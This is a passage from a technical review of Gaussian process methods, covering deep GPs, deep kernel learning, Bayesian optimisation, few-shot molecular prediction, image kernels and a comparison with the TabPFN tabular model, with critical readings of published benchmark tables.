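| GP on the detailed runs only | 0.119 (90%) | 0.159 (93%) |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.052 (60%) | 0.149 (97%) |
| Hierarchical kriging | 0.035 (70%) | 0.142 (90%) |
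| BayHEm | 0.031 (80%) | 0.147 (87%) |
| Deep GP | 0.124 (90%) | 0.079 (100%) |

The deep GP was the least accurate emulator for the tsunami and by far the most accurate for plant growth. The tsunami outputs varied smoothly and ten runs were probably too few to learn f, while the plant model's outputs changed more abruptly. But as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, the two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

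The coverage figures are coarse because each tsunami run counts for ten percentage points. If the intervals were correct and the runs independent, four or more misses out of ten would happen about 0.1% of the time, so the Kennedy and O'Hagan model was almost certainly overconfident. Two or more misses would happen about 9% of the time, so BayHEm's 80% coverage is weak evidence of overconfidence. All 30 plant runs would fall inside correct intervals 21% of the time, so full coverage there doesn't show that the deep GP's intervals are too wide.

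The plant test also omits an obvious alternative, a single GP trained on 80 detailed runs. A detailed run takes only twice as long as a coarse one, so 80 detailed runs would have used the same computing budget as the 30 detailed and 100 coarse runs. The single GP in the table was trained on only 30 detailed runs.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best design in as few experiments as possible. A model predicts the outcome of every untried design, and a rule then picks the next experiment from the predictions and their error bars. One common rule maximises the expected improvement. If the lowest value so far is b and the prediction for a design has mean μ and standard deviation s, then

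expected improvement = (b − μ)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (b − μ)/s,

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of a standard Gaussian.

Suppose b is 1. A design with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. A second design with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1 has an expected improvement of 0.31, so the search tries it first even though its predicted value is worse. If an overconfident model gave the second design a standard deviation of 0.1, its expected improvement would fall to 0.001 and the search would choose the first design instead. Overconfidence can therefore make a search miss the best region.

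*Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Gaussian Processes*, by Hebbal, Brevault and colleagues (2019), reports an early test with deep GPs. The formula for expected improvement assumes a Gaussian prediction, but a deep GP's prediction isn't exactly Gaussian, so they estimated the improvement from random draws. They found a Gaussian approximation good enough where the inner layers were almost linear. The table shows the average gap between the lowest value found and the true minimum over 50 repetitions.

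| Problem | Inputs | Evaluations | Gap, ordinary GP | Gap, deep GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint with a sudden jump | 2 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Trid function | 10 | 150 | 189 | 3.3 |
| Hartmann function | 6 | 90 | 0.174 | 0.072 |

On the first problem, the gap was smallest with three layers, at 0.014, and grew again with four and five. Hebbal and colleagues attribute the increase to too few training steps for the deeper models. The difference between the ordinary GP and the two-layer model was within the noise.

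The Trid result is less decisive than it looks. The function's values range from −210 to about 100,000, which makes it difficult for a GP with a constant mean. But Trid is a quadratic, so a standard quadratic regression with 66 coefficients could find its minimum exactly from 66 noiseless evaluations. The ordinary GP's results on Trid and Hartmann also came from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may be due to the software.

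The Hartmann function is equally smooth everywhere, so a deep GP should have no particular advantage. In a separate test of prediction on this function, the deep GP had slightly lower error than the GP (0.292 compared with 0.301) but a much worse log likelihood (−1,386 compared with −566). Better error bars are therefore unlikely to explain why the deep GP searched better.

The most realistic problem was designing a solid-fuel rocket booster, with four design variables and constraints on its structure, geometry and weight. Searches with both models found the best design, which adds 4,738 metres per second to the rocket's speed. In ten repetitions, the search settled near that design after 12 added simulations with the deep GP and 24 with the ordinary GP. Hebbal and colleagues did not test DKL.

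### Few-shot prediction for molecules

In drug discovery, a laboratory may have only a few dozen measurements of the property it wants to predict, but have measurements of many other properties from earlier projects. Training a deep kernel on the new measurements alone risks the overfitting that Ober and colleagues described. Meta-learning uses the earlier projects, or tasks, to learn features that work for new ones.

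Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, split each task into a support set for fitting and a query set for testing. Let w be the network's weights and θ the kernel settings, such as the lengthscale and noise variance. Training repeats three steps:

1. For each task, keep w fixed and choose the θ that maximises the marginal likelihood on the support set. Call it θ*.
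2. Predict the query set and compute the loss Q, the negative log probability of the true values.
3. Change w to reduce the average of Q over all the tasks.

For a new property, only the first step is necessary. It adjusts a handful of numbers and leaves the features alone.

The third step has to allow for the fact that θ* changes with w. Its gradient is

dQ/dw = ∂Q/∂w + (∂Q/∂θ*)(∂θ*/∂w).

Following every step of the inner fit would take too much memory. But at the optimum the derivative of the support loss S with respect to θ is zero, and the implicit function theorem then gives

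∂θ*/∂w = −(∂²S/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²S/∂θ∂w.

For example, if S = (θ − 2w)², the second derivatives are 2 and −4, so the formula gives 2, which is correct because the best θ is 2w. The matrix to invert is tiny because there are so few kernel settings.

This procedure limits overfitting in two ways. First, fitting the support set does not in itself improve Q, which scores only molecules left out of the inner fit. Second, the features must work for many tasks. In the earlier four-point example, pairing point 1 with 3 and point 2 with 4 gained 2.30 nats because it matched the targets 1, −1, 1, −1. If another task gives the same points the targets 1, 1, −1, −1, that arrangement lowers the task's log marginal likelihood by 2.30 nats at the same kernel settings. An arrangement that fits only chance patterns in one task therefore gains nothing on average.

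Ordinary DKL is the special case in which every parameter adapts to the single task. Deep kernel transfer, an earlier method, instead shares every parameter across tasks, including the noise variance and lengthscale. This can underfit because some laboratory tests are much noisier than others. Chen and colleagues report that their intermediate version significantly outperformed earlier methods on a range of few-shot molecular tasks. However, their version needs a large collection of related tasks, which a one-off simulation study doesn't have.

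### Images and text

A deep GP with standard kernels compares raw pixels in its first layer, so it handles small shifts of an image as badly as a single GP does. For example, if a row of ten pixels is dark (0) except for a bright pixel (1) in fourth place, the squared distance between the original row and the shifted one is 2 whether the bright pixel moves one place or four.

A convolutional kernel compares small patches instead. If x[p] is the patch of image x at position p, and each image has P patches, a simple version is

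k(x, x′) = (1/P²) Σ_p Σ_q k_patch(x[p], x′[q]).

In the example, with patches of three pixels, moving the bright pixel from fourth to fifth place leaves the collection of patches unchanged, so the two rows are identical to the kernel. This discards too much information if position matters, but giving each position its own weight restores some of it. In a convolutional deep GP, each hidden layer applies one GP to every patch and arranges the outputs as a new image for the next layer. The computation grows quickly with the number of patches. A 32 × 32 image has 784 patches of 5 × 5 pixels, so comparing two images takes about 615,000 patch comparisons. Using patches as the inducing points reduces this to 784 comparisons between each image and each inducing patch.

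The other option is a hybrid that passes the image through a network g and puts a deep GP on the features, f_L(… f₁(g(x)) …). The user can freeze the network and fit the deep GP to the stored features, or train everything together on the ELBO. Compared with DKL, the hybrid lets the smoothness vary across the feature space. But it does not fix feature collapse, because no later layer can separate inputs that g maps to the same features. Xu and colleagues used such a hybrid for their CIFAR-10 results.

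For text, *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* compares DKL with the same networks trained in the ordinary way. The task is to predict how well a patient will see, using 402,552 visit records from 67,691 patients. A pretrained language model, clinical-BERT, turns the diagnoses and medications into fixed embeddings, and a trainable sequence network then processes each patient's history. The table shows averages over ten runs. A difference of 0.1 logMAR is one line on an eye chart.

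| Network | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, DKL | Within 0.1 logMAR, ordinary | Within 0.1 logMAR, DKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.1166 | 0.1075 | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| LSTM | 0.1156 | 0.1184 | 57.9% | 59.7% |
| GRU | 0.1106 | 0.1113 | 56.4% | 53.8% |
| Transformer | 0.1068 | 0.1061 | 53.4% | 53.1% |

DKL had the lower squared error with two of the four networks, and only the simple recurrent network improved much, so the GP had little consistent effect on accuracy here. The researchers describe the uncertainty as calibrated and cite the transformer's 53.1%, but that figure measures accuracy rather than calibration.

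### Tabular foundation models

On small tables, both constructions now compete with models that need no fitting to each new table. One of these, TabPFN, is a transformer network trained on a huge number of synthetic data sets to predict hidden values from the visible ones. It takes an entire new table as input and returns a predictive distribution for each new row. The result approximates Bayesian prediction, with a prior set by the synthetic data instead of a kernel.

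Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with ordinary GPs, both with default settings. They did not test DKL or deep GPs. The table shows some of their results on data with little noise, as medians over 20 training sets. The error and the interval score are both relative to the standard deviation of the target, and lower is better. The interval score is the average width of the 95% intervals plus 40 times the distance by which values fall outside them.

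| Function | Inputs | Examples | Error, GP | Error, TabPFN | Interval score, GP | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing weight | 10 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.073 | 0.167 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
| Ackley | 40 | 1,600 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 1.182 | 1.114 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.588 | 0.500 |
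| Dixon–Price | 40 | 1,600 | 0.431 | 0.231 | 2.086 | 1.141 |

The GP far outperformed TabPFN on functions that suited its kernel, such as Griewank, but did much worse on Rosenbrock and Dixon–Price, where more data increased TabPFN's lead. With 100 examples of the ten-input Rosenbrock function, the interval scores were 2.21 for the GP and 2.08 for TabPFN. Rosenbrock and Dixon–Price are both fourth-degree polynomials that change much faster in some regions than in others, so a deep GP might also improve on the ordinary GP there.

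On the buckling problem, which includes categorical inputs, the GP's error with 40 examples was less than half of TabPFN's, but its intervals were far too narrow. Their average width was only 0.044, and nearly all of the score for its intervals was the penalty for values outside them. With 160 examples, the GP was better on both measures.

On the 1,600 Dixon–Price examples, the GP took 867 seconds on a CPU. TabPFN took 117 seconds on the same CPU and 4.8 seconds on a GPU. On 100 examples of the wing-weight function, the GP took about one second and TabPFN took 22 seconds on the CPU.

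TabPFN predicts only one target at a time, which would be a handicap for problems like the heart simulation, where modelling the outputs jointly instead of separately reduced the error of the GP with inducing points from 0.078 to 0.0080.
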